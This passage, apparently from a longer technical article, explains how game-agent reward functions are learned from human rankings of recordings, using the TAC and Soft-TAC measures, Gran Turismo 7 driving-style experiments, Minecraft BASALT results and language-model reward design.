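P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a reward function that gets 60 of 66 pairs right has a TAC of 0.82. Like accuracy, it therefore has the weakness of counting all pairs equally.

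#### Training on the measure

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* turns this measure into a training loss. Like the ordinary ranks in R4, a count of correct pairs gives no gradient, so Soft-TAC replaces it with a smooth curve:

L = 1 − average of tanh(αD)

D is the return of the preferred recording minus that of the other, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constant α, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how steeply it rises. Apart from scaling, this is the same as the loss 1 − P that researchers have used with vision-language judges, so here too, labels that the reward function can't fit have little effect on training.

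The paper illustrates this with five items valued 0 to 4, each with a reward of w times its value. In four comparisons of neighbouring values, the higher value is correctly labelled as preferred. In a fifth comparison, 2 is wrongly labelled as preferred to 4. Cross-entropy is lowest when w is about 0.53, where the wrong label balances the four correct ones, but the Soft-TAC loss keeps falling as w grows.

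#### Gran Turismo 7

The researchers applied both losses to the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the reward is a weighted sum of features that engineers designed. They learned only one or two of the weights and left the others fixed.

To reward fast driving, a program ranked 56 solo drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 comparisons. The researchers used these to learn how much weight the reward function should give to progress along the track, then trained new agents to drive all 552 cars in the game.

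| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC clearly did better. The researchers found that under cross-entropy, the labels that the weight couldn't fit cancelled out the others, as in the example with five items. But if the loss keeps falling as a weight grows, the final weight depends partly on when training stops, so the ranking alone may not explain the value of 7.0. An engineer who wanted faster laps could also have tried a larger weight by hand.

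The experiment on aggressive and timid driving is more relevant to designers because people did the ranking. Experts watched videos of 79 races in groups of mostly three or five and ordered each group from most aggressive to most timid, without seeing any measurements. This gave 118 comparisons. The researchers learned two weights, a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions:

| Reward | Overtaking reward | Collision penalty |
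|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | about 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy changed the weights in the same direction, but Soft-TAC changed them more. Its aggressive agents left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy, but they didn't overtake significantly more or finish higher. Its timid agents collided less and finished further back than agents with the default reward. They also seemed more cautious than the cross-entropy agents, though those differences could be due to chance.

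Twenty-one short rankings by people were enough to produce two recognisably different drivers. But the engineers had already supplied features for overtaking and collisions, which left only two numbers to find. The recordings also came from agents that the researchers had trained to drive in different styles, so the contrast between recordings was probably sharper than in ordinary play.

### Minecraft tasks that have no score

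The BASALT competitions tested agents on four tasks in Minecraft that are hard to express as a reward: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals in a village and building a house. People watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team, NotYourRL, that trained a reward network on automatically ranked clips. The team ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The network predicted the order correctly more than 80 percent of the time in all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team submitted a version trained only by imitation and came third.

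The team suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. That seems right, because a network can satisfy these rules by detecting how a human moves the camera or how late in the game it is, and neither helps an agent build a waterfall. Human judges might have ranked clips by what the player had achieved, but the team ran out of time to use them.

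Two teams in the 2022 competition, KAIROS and KABasalt, set out to learn rewards from human comparisons of the agent's play. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.73 |
| Organisers' copying agent | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
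| Random play | −1.35 |

Both teams won prizes for their research ideas, but neither beat plain copying. GoUp won by combining trained image detectors with hand-written scripts. Reward learning was difficult under the contest's limits, which allowed each entry at most four days of training on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. The results are better evidence that the approach was hard to get working than that it can't work.

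### How far have real designers tested this?

Nobody seems to have asked working game designers to rank recordings by style, trained a character on those rankings and then asked the designers whether it behaved as they wanted. In 2021, Microsoft's researchers listed a user study as the next step. In the Gran Turismo study, experts did rank recordings by style, but the researchers judged the resulting agents by counting collisions, overtaking attempts and similar events.

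The Sony researchers tested TAC with 11 people who train reinforcement learning agents. Each had to choose eight reward weights for a spacecraft in Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of videos. Agents trained on the chosen weights landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the participant had seen the TAC for each set of weights they tried, and 20 percent if not. Participants who saw it also found the work less demanding. But the groups had only six and five people, and TAC did not reliably predict individual results. One participant's weights had a TAC of 0.68 and produced an agent that never landed on the pad, while another's had a TAC of 0.62 and produced one that always did.

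Human judgements have worked less well when a neural network has to find the features itself. The same researchers trained reward networks on people's ratings of two simulated robots. In Hopper, one of the two, agents scored 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

A designer who can describe a style in words may not need to rank anything. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote reward functions for Gran Turismo 7 from a one-sentence description. A vision-language model compared the resulting agents, and one of the researchers commented on the best one before the next round. All ten final agents kept within limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three finished higher on average than Sony's superhuman driver. Without the human comments, only three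 of the ten kept within the limits. When asked, the system also produced agents that drifted or drove in reverse.

Ma and colleagues checked the vision-language model against ten people who knew the game. The model agreed with them 74 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent agreement among the people themselves. The researchers also used TAC to discard poor reward functions before training, but found that TAC reliably predicted the better agent only after about 100 comparisons, more than any of their runs had collected. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) also uses a language model to shape behaviour that a designer specifies.

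Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, let the user change the style after training. Their agents learn from

reward = task reward + θ₁ × style reward 1 + θ₂ × style reward 2 + …

and receive the values of θ as part of their input. During training, the program keeps changing these values, so one agent learns many ways to do the same task. In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, an agent learned 18 styles, such as fighting with a particular weapon, and a negative value could make it avoid that weapon.

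In this system, engineers write the style rewards by hand, which is easy for "use this weapon" but much harder for "be stealthy". A designer could instead rank recordings from most to least stealthy, and a network trained on that ranking could supply the stealth reward. The task reward would stay in place to keep the character heading for its goal.
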